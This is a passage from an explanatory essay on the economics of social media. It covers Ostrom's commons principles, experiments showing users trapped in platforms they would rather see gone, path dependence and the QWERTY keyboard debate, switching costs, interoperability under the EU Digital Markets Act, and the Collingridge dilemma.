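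Contributions rise substantially when players can talk face to face, and some players will pay to punish those who give little. This punishment can make cooperation stable, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* reports that the net gain was low and came only after many rounds.

Ostrom's explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who will contribute as long as enough others do. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment with 136 people, 40 per cent preferred mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperative partner, although cheating would have paid them much more. For them the game was a stag hunt, so reassurance that others would cooperate could work. But this willingness can fade. In another experiment, only 19 per cent of 72 players had that preference after 12 rounds with randomly changing partners.

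Outside the laboratory, Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had governed them for generations. They had protected the resource and created the rules for doing so, even though people could benefit from the rules without helping to create them. In 1990 she identified eight conditions that helped explain their success. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these conditions against 91 studies and 77 cases. For every condition, at least twice as many cases supported it as contradicted it. However, many case descriptions did not mention every condition. All of the cases also concerned communities that manage natural resources, and a platform with billions of users fits the conditions poorly.

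| Ostrom's condition | Does a platform with billions of users meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Partly. Accounts mark out users, but some are false and the effects reach people without one. |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Mostly not. Much the same product serves very different countries. |
| Most people affected can help to change the rules | No. Facebook abolished its votes in 2012. |
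| Monitors who are users or answer to them | No. Moderators mainly answer to the company. |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Yes, for users, who often get a warning before a ban. |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly. Users can appeal, mostly to the company itself. |
| A government that respects users' right to make their own rules | Partly. Users may organise, but this gives them no power over the product. |
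| Several layers of organisation, from local groups upwards | Partly. Group administrators make rules, within limits that the company sets. |

The comparison is imperfect because a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others, whereas a social network generally becomes more useful as more people join. On a social network, people can instead use up things like attention, privacy and civility, which are harder to measure than a catch.

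Platform size does not explain every failure in the table, since a company could let a random sample of its users write some of the rules and could appoint monitors who answer to them. Building trust among billions of strangers is much harder, and Ostrom does not think outside rules always make up for a lack of trust. She concludes that weak outside enforcement may be worse than none, because it discourages people from developing their own norms while leaving cheats little to fear. The minimum age of 13, which companies long enforced by asking for a date of birth, may have had this effect on some families.

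Ostrom's conditions are easier to meet in small groups. Thirty families with children in the same class know who belongs, can agree on a rule about phones, and will soon hear if someone breaks it. They can keep their own children off an app, but they cannot change how the app works.

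## Does using a platform show that people want it to exist?

People who complain about social media usually keep using it, and some economists would give more weight to the use than to the complaints. Under the principle of revealed preference, what people choose is better evidence of what they want than what they say. Nobody has to have an Instagram account, and closing one takes a few minutes, so anyone who keeps an account presumably gets more out of it than they would from spending the time another way. Complaining in a survey takes little effort, whereas using an app for two hours a day means giving up two hours of something else. Most users have also had years to find out what they are getting. On this view, adopting a platform is a form of consent, and if each user gains from a free service, it is hard to see how they could be worse off as a group.

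The economist Tyler Cowen pressed a similar point in *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media* (2024), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Haidt, a psychologist, blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in mental illness among teenagers. Cowen asked him why young people would not use new tools to cut their screen time if it made them so miserable. He said that anyone could switch off Twitter's ranking with one click, and he expected more groups of friends to drop out of the bad parts of social media together, much as he and his high-school friends had skipped parties. He accepted that Instagram probably leaves girls aged 12 to 14 worse off.

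Economists have also estimated how much the platforms are worth to their users. Since the platforms charge nothing, researchers ask people how much money they would want in return for leaving. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19,923 American users and estimated that a month's access was worth an average of $101 to Facebook users, $91 to Instagram users, $87 to LinkedIn users and $78 to X users. Across all American users, that comes to between $53 billion a year for X and $215 billion for Facebook.

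### Two ways to measure a benefit

Using a platform does not show that people want it to exist, because someone who closes an Instagram account still lives among people who use Instagram. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, gives the example of a party that you attend because your friends will be there and might be offended if you stayed away, although you would be relieved if the host cancelled. Your presence shows that you would rather go than stay at home while your friends go, but not that you are glad there is a party.

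Four economists made this distinction measurable in the *American Economic Review*. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, write *u*(1, *X*) for what a person gets from using a product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) for what the same person gets from going without. With *p* for the price, a user's gain can then mean two things:

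Individual consumer surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*)

Product market surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, 0)

Individual consumer surplus compares using the product with going without it while others still use it. Product market surplus compares using it with a world in which nobody does, which the economists value at *u*(0, 0) = 0. The first measure minus the second is −*u*(0, *X*), the loss from being left out.

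Suppose that going to a party would leave you $20 worse off than if there were no party, and staying at home while your friends go would leave you $70 worse off. You would pay up to $50 for a ticket, so your individual surplus is $50. You would also pay up to $20 to have the party cancelled, so your product market surplus is −$20. Bursztyn and colleagues call this combination of positive individual surplus and negative product market surplus a product market trap. Earlier research had generally assumed that people who do not use a product lose nothing when others do. Under that assumption the two measures are equal, so a trap is impossible.

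### What the students answered

In the summer of 2023 the researchers recruited American college students through College Pulse, a company that runs a student survey panel. The first group answered questions about TikTok. Some weeks later, a second group was randomly assigned to answer questions about either Instagram or navigation apps such as Google Maps. The main analysis leaves out students who failed attention checks or twice disagreed with the valuation implied by their own answers. That left 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, 272 Maps users and 361 people who did not use the platform they were asked about.

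The method gave students a reason to state their true price. Each chose repeatedly between keeping the account and closing it for four weeks in return for a sum of money, and the software adjusted the sum until it narrowed the student's price to a range of $20. A computer would later draw an offer at random. A student whose price was below the offer would close the account and receive the full offer, while one whose price was above it would keep the account and receive nothing. Exaggerating therefore couldn't raise the payment, but it could make a student miss an offer they would have been glad to accept. Students who closed their accounts would have to send screenshots of their phone use, and the researchers would also check their profiles.

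Students first named a price for leaving while everyone else at their university stayed on. The researchers then described a much larger study, which they would run at any university where two-thirds of the students signed up. Students named a second price on the understanding that the researchers had also offered the other participants money to leave.

For the third measure, each student chose whether all participants at the university, including themselves, would leave the platform or nobody would. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for leaving. Students first chose with no money for themselves under either option. Those who wanted everyone to leave then said how much money they would give up to make that happen, and the rest said how much they would want to be paid to agree. A student could not make the others leave and stay on alone, because the study would end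 for everybody if the student who had decided went back.

The table gives the average answers of users. A negative sum means that users would pay.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment they want for leaving alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Payment they want if others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Payment they want for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share who put a negative value on the product's presence | 60% | 46% | 26% |

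Some sources, including Sunstein and *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026), give different figures for TikTok, $59 and $28, which come from a 2023 draft.

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user, but the same person would have paid $24 for a month in which nobody on campus had it. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a cost of being left out of 55 − (−24), or $79, for TikTok, and 47 − (−6), or $53, for Instagram. People without an account are already left out, so their answers are a rough check on these sums. On average, they would have paid $65 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram, although only 25 people answered the Instagram question.

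### Which of the two games is it?

The second price makes it possible to fill in a payoff table for the average TikTok user, like those for Ana and Ben's two games. All values are in dollars, relative to a campus without TikTok.

| Average TikTok user | Others are asked to leave | Others stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Uses TikTok | 39 | −24 |
| Goes without | 0 | −79 |

The average student is better off using TikTok whether or not the others do, but is worse off when everyone uses it (−24) than when nobody does (0). This makes it a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, the average student would be content to leave once the others had gone, but here that student would still want $39 to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may like being among the few who still see what is happening on the app. They conclude that helping people to coordinate might not be enough on its own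 to end the trap.

Users varied widely around the average. About 8 per cent of TikTok users would have left alone without payment, and 28 per cent would have done so if others were also asked to leave. For Instagram the shares were 14 and 31 per cent. So for roughly one user in five or six, leaving was a coordination problem that an assurance contract might solve. The true share could be larger, because the second question said only that others on campus had received an offer, not that they had left, and friends elsewhere would still be posting. The students' answers also drifted towards the first sum the software showed them. When the researchers corrected for this among the 240 TikTok users they could test, the average price given in answer to the second question fell from $50 to $32, and the share who wanted no payment rose from 9 to 24 per cent.

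### How much the Maps answers matter

The researchers included Maps to test whether their method would make any product look like a trap. It did not, since the average user wanted $17 to agree that everyone should give up navigation apps. But the subtraction that gave $79 for TikTok gives $32 for Maps, even though hardly anybody feels excluded for not having Google Maps. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this is because some students dislike large technology companies, or dislike seeing other people on their phones.

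If the same motives affected the social media answers, only $21 of Instagram's $53 gap is specific to Instagram. For TikTok the remainder is $47, though this comparison is looser because those students answered earlier. On a harsher reading, the third question lowers every answer by $32, whatever the product. Adding that amount back would turn TikTok's −$24 into $8 and Instagram's −$6 into $26, and the average user would not be in a trap. I doubt that the whole $32 is an error, since a student may sincerely want fewer people staring at phones, but the averages depend on how much of it is.

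Even without that correction, the finding is weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. Answers varied so widely that Instagram's −$6 has a margin of error of about $14 either way, so its average user may have been slightly better off because it exists. The median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10, while the median TikTok user would have paid $10.

### What kept the unhappy users there

The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. In this group, 76 per cent of Instagram users and 40 per cent of TikTok users gave answers that the researchers classed as fear of missing out. Entertainment was the next most common reason for Instagram, at 21 per cent. Among the TikTok users, 33 per cent mentioned addiction and 31 per cent entertainment. Thirteen Maps users also preferred a world without the apps, and nine of them said they still used the apps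 because they were useful.

The fear-of-missing-out category in Bursztyn and colleagues' coding scheme was broad enough to include a wish to stay connected, which is an ordinary reason to value a network. The researchers also asked how people would feel if they alone left. Of the Instagram users who wanted a world without it, 38 per cent expressed a fear of missing out, 35 per cent said it would make little difference to them and 18 per cent expected to benefit. So about half of these users did not seem to think that leaving by themselves would hurt them, and habit or addiction may explain why they stay better than other people's use does. A trap in the economists' sense does not require addiction, but the two can occur together, and a group agreement would do less for somebody who cannot stop scrolling.

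### Who answered, and what they thought they were answering

Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a study that might require them to leave, and people who love a platform may well have refused. The researchers also asked the Instagram refusers whether they would prefer a world without Instagram. 39 per cent said they would, compared with 57 per cent of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size still gives about 47 per cent. Fear of missing out was a common reason for refusing, so the refusers probably included some of the people with the most to lose by leaving while others stayed.

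All the participants were college students, with an average age of 21, and 72 per cent of the users were women. They answered during the summer holidays, when they saw less of each other and may have relied on the apps more. The study therefore provides little evidence about, for example, a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to follow a local football club.

Students also may not have believed that the large study would take place, and any who thought it impossible could have answered carelessly without consequence. Students in the Instagram and Maps groups put the chance of its happening at about 45 per cent on average. College Pulse had signed up only about 7 per cent of undergraduates at the universities involved, far short of two-thirds, and the study never ran anywhere. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception, but say they saw no other practical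 way to ask the question.

Instagram users who thought the large study relatively likely would have paid $19 for everyone to leave, whereas those who thought it less likely would have wanted to be paid $4. The researchers take this to mean that their estimate is cautious, because the students who took the question most seriously were the most negative. But students who disliked Instagram may have thought the study more likely because they assumed that others shared their opinion and would sign up.

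When surveyed, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, well below the 60 per cent who would have paid for everyone to leave. The two-thirds who preferred to keep TikTok would still have paid $15 on average for a campus-wide month without it. Perhaps many of them wanted a shared break from the app rather than a world in which it had never existed. The paid measure may also include some careless answers, since 26 per cent of Maps users put a negative value on navigation apps while only 5 per cent wanted a world without them. For Instagram, however, the survey gave the higher share, 57 per cent against 46. Together, the two measures suggest that between a third and three-fifths of TikTok users in this sample, and about half of Instagram users, would have liked the platform to go away, at least for a time.

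### Do the large benefits contradict the trap?

Aral and colleagues measured how much people would want to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. This is individual consumer surplus, which the students also valued highly, so the two sets of results are compatible. A platform can be worth $215 billion a year by this measure and have a negative value by the other.

The average adult may not be in a trap. The average Instagram user in the larger survey valued a month at $91. If being left out cost that person $53, as it did the students, the product market surplus would still be $38. The studies used different methods, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the cost of being left out has to be very large to cancel the benefits. Aral and colleagues attribute only 8 to 24 per cent of a platform's value to users' direct connections, which suggests that adults use these products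 for much besides keeping up with friends. They also found that among users of features such as Facebook Messenger, people with lower incomes valued the platform more than richer people did, so some of the largest losses from closing a platform might fall on people with little money.

The estimated benefit also depends on how researchers ask about it. In a nationally representative survey that Sunstein describes, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to keep the service but wanted $99 to give it up. Sunstein thinks that the low figure is partly a protest against being charged for something free, and that neither figure is a reliable guide to wellbeing.

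He also discusses a 2020 experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to leave for four weeks. Those who left became happier, less anxious and less depressed than those who stayed, but they knew less about politics. The improvement was small, about 25 to 40 per cent of the usual effect of therapy. Yet when the researchers asked how much money they would want to stay off Facebook for another month, the median answer was about $86, down from $100 before the experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people choose what makes them happier.

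This result is also a problem for the trap explanation. People who left Facebook while their friends stayed felt better, whereas students in the later experiment expected to be worse off if they left a platform alone. Facebook is a different product from the ones in that experiment, and a happiness scale may miss something people care about, such as contact with relatives. But Bursztyn and colleagues allow that people may also overestimate how much they would lose by being left out. If so, some could leave without waiting for others, though the $86 suggests that even a month away does little to persuade them.

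Cowen's example of the skipped parties fits this evidence better than his argument about choice does. Haidt replied that the friends had enjoyed themselves because they were together. The evidence is compatible with Cowen's prediction that more friends will leave together, since friends who do so avoid much of the harm of being left out, but a student whose friends stay does not have that option.

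### From a trap to a rule

The economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton have modelled how a product that many people dislike could spread. In their model, some people, whom they call instigators, join early because they gain status from being seen. Others dislike the platform but join when staying away disadvantages them enough. Donaldson, who describes the model, reports that platforms gain from intensifying competition for status because it brings in more users.

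In a June 2026 policy paper, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that a company can raise demand without improving its product, by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without an account, and X does not show them full threads. They favour rules against features that mainly do this, and suggest that regulators could change the default settings for notifications. They see the trap as one more argument for age limits, but doubt that restricting adults would make sense, because older people may fear missing out less and many users benefit. In their own sample, 40 per cent of TikTok users and 54 per cent of Instagram users did not want everyone to leave.

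The two groups of economists disagree about taxes. Bursztyn and colleagues think that even a small tax on use might help, because a smaller network would put less pressure on people outside it. Akerlof and his co-authors find that a tax equal to the harm each user causes may leave a bad network in place, since no single user's departure noticeably changes its size. Ending the network might take a ban or a tax heavy enough to break it up. Who is right depends on how users' thresholds are spread, since a small tax will do little if most people stay only because most others do.

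The policy paper also mentions voluntary agreements to spend time offline. It discloses that some of its authors founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other firms to organise these agreements, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. The authors say it is an open question whether many people will take it up, and their experiment could not show whether students who left together for four weeks would stay away afterwards.

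## Why do early choices in a market become costly to reverse?

The network effect is one kind of what economists call increasing returns to adoption. Another arises when a technology improves because people use it. In 1983 the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out what happens when two technologies with increasing returns compete. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected his paper on this over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

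Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets ahead by chance, everyone has reason to use it too, and a small reward for driving on the other side would not persuade anyone to switch.

### Two apps and a run of luck

Suppose two messaging apps, A and B, appear at the same time. Customers arrive one by one in random order, choose an app and keep it. Half are photographers, who like A's camera, and half are gamers, who like B's voice chat. Each existing user makes an app worth $2 more to the next customer.

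| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | $17 + $2 for each earlier user of A | $10 + $2 for each earlier user of B |
| Gamer | $10 + $2 for each earlier user of A | $21 + $2 for each earlier user of B |

At first photographers choose A and gamers choose B. Photographers like A better by $7, so they start choosing B once it leads by four users, a lead worth $8. Gamers like B better by $11, so they start choosing A once it leads by six. In general, customers choose the app they like less when its lead exceeds *d*/*r*, where *d* is the strength of their preference in dollars and *r* is the bonus for each earlier user.

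Until then, each new customer is equally likely to be a photographer, who adds one to A's lead, or a gamer, who subtracts one. A wins the market if it gets six ahead before B gets four ahead. The chance of that is 4/(4 + 6), or 40 per cent, and the contest lasts 6 × 4 = 24 customers on average. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* takes this form and shows that one side is certain to win eventually.

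B is the better app for this market, because the average customer would get $2 more if everyone used B than if everyone used A. Yet A wins four times in ten, even though every customer chooses what is best for them on the day they arrive. The result depends on the order of arrival. With six photographers and four gamers, all ten end up on A if the photographers come first and on B if the gamers come first. This is path dependence, in which the outcome of a process depends on its early steps, including accidental ones. Without the bonus, photographers would always choose A and gamers B, and the market would split about evenly in the long run.

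The cost of reversing the result grows quickly. When A first gets six ahead, the next gamer prefers it by only $1, so a $2 discount on B would reopen the contest. After another 100 customers, the same gamer would need a discount of more than $201. Arthur concluded that a government that waits has poor options, because small subsidies have no effect and a large one may just make the other product dominant.

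This simplified model assumes that customers cannot wait, use both apps or change their minds, and that they consider only past adopters, not who may join later. It also assumes that nobody owns the apps, so nobody can cut prices to build an early lead. If the bonus stops growing once an app is big enough, both apps can survive.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known real example is the typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, changed the alphabetical key order of his early machine so that the metal bars carrying the letters would clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 machines with the QWERTY layout, and rival designs without this problem were appearing. One rival keyboard put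 the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words, in the row where the fingers rest. Even so, the industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

David traced QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which its first teachers adapted to the Remington. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Manufacturers could cheaply change the keys on new machines, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. David thought that competition had pushed the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on a keyboard patented by August Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days.

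*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) challenged that evidence, as did a shorter article by the same economists, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the Navy's report, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75 per cent faster, while 18 who took further training on QWERTY became 28 per cent faster. But the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and according to a later researcher he ran the experiment himself.

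Earle Strong retested the Dvorak and QWERTY keyboards for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists who switched from QWERTY to Dvorak needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They and ten matched QWERTY typists then continued training, and the QWERTY group improved faster.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued, without relying on any typing test, that firms with large typing pools would hardly have refused training that paid for itself in ten days, a return of about 2,200 per cent a year. David had pointed out that employers have little reason to pay for a skill that typists can take to another job. That might explain why a firm would pass up training that takes three years to pay for itself, but it is a poor explanation when the training takes only ten days to do so.

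Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people use "path dependence" for quite different situations. Someone may part their hair on the left for life because of a childhood whim, which harms nobody. A buyer may choose a machine that later proves second-rate, though nobody could have known this at the time. They see a market failure only where people could have recognised and avoided the mistake, or could now correct it for less than it costs them, and they think such cases are rare.

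David answered in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) that he had never meant path dependence to imply inefficiency. It means that a process cannot escape the effects of its own history, whether or not the result is wasteful. This is a fair account of the theory, but it retreats somewhat from his 1985 claim that QWERTY was the wrong system.

Later work has made the keyboard look less like an accident. Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) reported evidence that strongly supported David and Arthur, but Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) argued that QWERTY was a deliberate and nearly optimal solution to the problem of jamming typebars. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, letters whose typebars were neighbours on the early machine's ring come up together only 146 times. With Dvorak's layout,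 the count would have been 2,358.

A keyboard layout can be a good solution to jamming typebars and remain in use after typebars are gone. Arthur thought this was the most common kind of lock-in. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, their skills and equipment depend on it. This can happen without bad luck or bad design. Railway gauge shows the same dependence, without the dispute over typing contests. As *Path Dependence* explains, a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it, so a company that changed gauge alone would have to move its freight to other wagons at every junction.

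In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for the QWERTY effect in the laboratory. They reported that in sixty contests their subjects never got stuck on the worse of two platforms, even when it had a substantial head start (quoted in Klein, *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, 2009). They concluded that the danger of getting stuck lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace" (quoted in Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). The experiment is good evidence that a head start alone need not trap people. It is weaker evidence about typists or Facebook users, who have years of practice or photographs to lose, unlike the laboratory subjects.

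### What ties people to a platform

A user who moves from one platform to another faces switching costs, the things they lose by moving. The most obvious loss is contacts, because a user's friends do not automatically follow them to a better app.

Stored content is easier to move, at least in part. A user can download ten years of photographs in an afternoon. But the comments on them belong to other people, and an album loses some of its value without those comments and the names of the people pictured.

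Habit makes a social media service harder to leave. Users know where everything is, and many open the app without deciding to. After a few years of clicks, the service's ranked feed can also predict fairly well what a person will watch, while a new service has no such data to start with.

Creators, the people who make videos and posts for an audience, have the most to lose by leaving a platform. A cookery teacher with 200,000 followers on one platform would start with none on another, and her income from sponsors depends on how many she has. If she stays, her followers have a reason to stay too.

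Advertisers tie users to an established platform indirectly. They go where the audience is and learn to use that platform's tools, so a new platform with few users earns little from each of them and has less money to pay creators or remove abuse.

People use their Facebook accounts to sign in to other websites, sell furniture and find out from groups when a football match has moved. Closing an account can cut them off from things unrelated to social networking, which are easy to forget until they stop working.

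These other ties probably matter a good deal, since Aral and colleagues attributed only a small part of a platform's value to direct connections. Established firms can also use politics to defend their position, but the economic ties would hold many users even without lobbying.

### What users expected from a TikTok ban

Users almost never all leave a platform at once, so researchers can rarely study what happens when they do. A US law that threatened to close TikTok on 19 January 2025 gave them a chance to study the prospect. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 earlier that month for *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025, revised 2026). On average, participants put the chance of a ban at 46 per cent, so they had reason to take questions about one seriously.

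The researchers assigned each participant Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat and asked how much they would have to be paid to give it up for four weeks. Participants answered for three situations: TikTok stays open, only the participant has to leave TikTok, and TikTok closes for everybody. The researchers promised to make real offers to one participant in ten. If people want more money to give up Instagram when TikTok is gone, Instagram partly replaces TikTok.

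The table gives the share of people who valued the other app more in one situation than in another, minus the share who valued it less, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Instagram | YouTube | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone leaves TikTok, against TikTok staying open | 13.9 | 24.4 | −0.7 |
| TikTok closes for everyone, against TikTok staying open | 48.1 | 41.8 | 14.8 |
| TikTok closes for everyone, against participant alone leaving | 25.0 | 16.0 | 15.5 |

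Snapchat is no replacement for TikTok when one user leaves, but it becomes one when everybody leaves, because the people with whom a user shared TikTok videos then need somewhere else to meet. In a follow-up survey of 601 users in March 2026, 59 per cent of those asked about Snapchat said that friends moving there would matter most. For YouTube, 61 per cent chose creators moving there. For Instagram, 40 per cent chose friends and 32 per cent chose creators.

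A higher price does not necessarily mean that people would be better off. Many of the survey's participants expected to be more afraid of missing out on the other apps after a ban, so part of the extra value is the pressure that Bursztyn and colleagues had measured among students. Participants also gave these valuations in advance. TikTok was offline for only about 14 hours, so nobody observed a month without it.

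The researchers therefore measured behaviour too. In autumn 2024, 808 undergraduates at the University of Chicago signed up to limit their combined use of TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. Usable phone records exist for 106 of them who had used either app the week before. They cut their time on the two apps by 32 minutes a day, but 27 minutes of that, or 86 per cent, went to other social apps. Their total screen time rose by 13 minutes.

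In earlier experiments, individuals who gave up one app moved between 9 and 41 per cent of the time they had spent on it to other social apps. The comparison with the Chicago study is suggestive at best, because that study had no control group and its volunteers were a small, self-selected part of one university. Nomo, in which Bursztyn and Gentzkow hold shares, also ran the challenge. Still, both kinds of evidence suggest that friends who leave TikTok together may well meet again on Instagram.

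### Leaving a firm without leaving the product

Arthur cites Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of a leader pulling away. But Myspace led first, and by the logic of the two apps its early lead should have kept it safe. News Corporation bought Myspace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold the site for about $35 million in 2011.

Three of the model's assumptions did not hold. Few American adults used social media in 2005, so most future users had not yet chosen a site. Newcomers also cared whether particular people used a site, not its total number of users. Facebook opened at one university after another, and on a campus where everyone had joined it, Myspace's millions of users elsewhere mattered little. Finally, people did not have to make a permanent choice. Accounts on both sites were free, so people could keep both until few people were active on the old one.

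TikTok got past the established networks in a different way. It shows people videos by strangers, chosen according to what they have watched before, so a newcomer can enjoy it without having friends there. People also did not have to give up other platforms to use it. Of the young TikTok users in the January 2025 experiment, 94 per cent also used Instagram and 96 per cent used YouTube. TikTok's owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, spent heavily on advertising, which is the strategy Arthur's model implies for a latecomer that can afford it.

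These cases support Liebowitz and Margolis up to a point. Where users had reason to want a different network, entrepreneurs found ways to attract them. But the people who left Myspace mostly went to another social network funded by advertising, and Instagram and YouTube responded to TikTok by adding short-video feeds. Users can switch companies and still be tied to the same kind of product. The argument that if there is a profitable way out, someone will take it works well for a better app but badly for a student who would pay to have everyone on campus off TikTok, because it is hard to build a business on keeping people off a product.

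In November 2025, an American judge ruled for Meta in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator. The regulator had argued that Facebook and Instagram dominated a market for keeping up with friends and family, but the judge found that TikTok and YouTube were reasonable substitutes. The regulator filed notice of an appeal in January 2026. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results support the ruling. If so, the results are also discouraging for anyone who hopes that competition will help people use less social media.

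### Taking the data, or keeping the friends

Two kinds of rules are meant to make it easier to leave a service. Data portability rules give people the right to take their information to another service. Interoperability rules require services to work with one another, as phone companies do when a customer of one calls a customer of another. Someone who switches phone companies and keeps the same number benefits from both.

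Interoperability reduces the advantage that Arthur's bonus gives the leading app. If users of A and B could reach each other perfectly, every earlier customer would add $2 to both apps, no lead would matter, and photographers and gamers would each keep their favourite. Partial interoperability prolongs the contest. Suppose a user of the other app adds $1.50 instead of nothing. Each additional user an app has over its rival is then worth only 50 cents, so B would have to be 15 ahead to win over photographers and A would have to be 23 ahead to win over gamers. The contest would last 345 customers on average instead of 24.

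| What ties the user | Does a copy of the data help? | Does interoperability help? |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | A little, since a list of names does not move the people | Yes, for the functions that it covers |
| Photographs and posts | Yes, though other people's comments may stay behind | Partly |
| Habits and a well-trained feed | Partly, if another service can learn from the viewing history | Hardly |
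| A creator's followers | Hardly | Yes, if they can follow from another service |
| Advertisers | Hardly | Hardly |
| Connected services | Hardly | Only if other websites accept a different login |

Since 2018, European Union data protection law has given people the right to receive the data they have provided in a machine-readable form. This was a modest help to people changing networks, because a file is useful only if another service can use it. The Digital Markets Act, whose main duties began to bind the largest platforms in March 2024, goes further by requiring those platforms to give users, and companies that users authorise, continuous, real-time access to the users' data.

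The Act also requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask. The duty first covered text, images, voice messages and files sent between two people. It extends to group chats two years after the European Commission designates a service, and to calls after four years. The Commission designated Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger in 2023. In November 2025, about twenty months after the duty began, Meta announced WhatsApp's first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, neither widely known. WhatsApp users in Europe must opt in to exchange messages with either. Two better-known rivals, Signal and Threema, had declined to connect because they thought it would weaken their users' privacy.

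Under the Act, WhatsApp has opened its encrypted messaging service to outside services, which opponents had called impractical. But it has only two small partners, so few people will find it easier to leave. The interoperability duty also covers messaging but not social networks, which legislators told the Commission to consider adding when it reviewed the law.

A rule that makes it easy to take contacts to a new network creates a privacy risk, because a friend list contains other people's information. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about their users' friends, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people in this way. Lawmakers who write such a rule have to decide whether the contacts get a choice. Connected services also have to agree on how to deal with spam and abuse, and a common standard can slow the introduction of new features.

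Interoperability could still help people who dislike a platform but fear being left out. Someone could give up Instagram's feed and receive a friend's party invitation through a quieter service. But interoperability would not help a person who would rather nobody posted photographs of the party, since those could then arrive through any app.

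## Why do public institutions act late?

The Digital Markets Act began to bind the largest platforms twenty years after Facebook opened. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, thought that even a capable government would usually act late. To prevent a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and still be able to change the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is new, people can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars call this combination of an early information problem and a later power problem the Collingridge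 dilemma.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Seventy years later the effects were obvious, but change was hard because so much else had come to depend on the car. Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment. The essay *Momentum* gives the example of the United States, where developers built remote suburbs for drivers and cities dismantled their public transport.

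David Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the information problem. An insurer can forecast house fires because many houses have burned down. In 1908 no country had ever had a hundred million cars, so nobody could list the possible effects, let alone say how likely each one was.

### Two decades of research on adolescents

Researchers still disagree about how far social media harms adolescents, although most teenagers in rich countries have used it for over a decade. Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook's staggered launch at American colleges, which began at Harvard in 2004, continued at Columbia, Stanford and Yale, and reached others over the next two years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined these launch dates with existing data on students' mental health.

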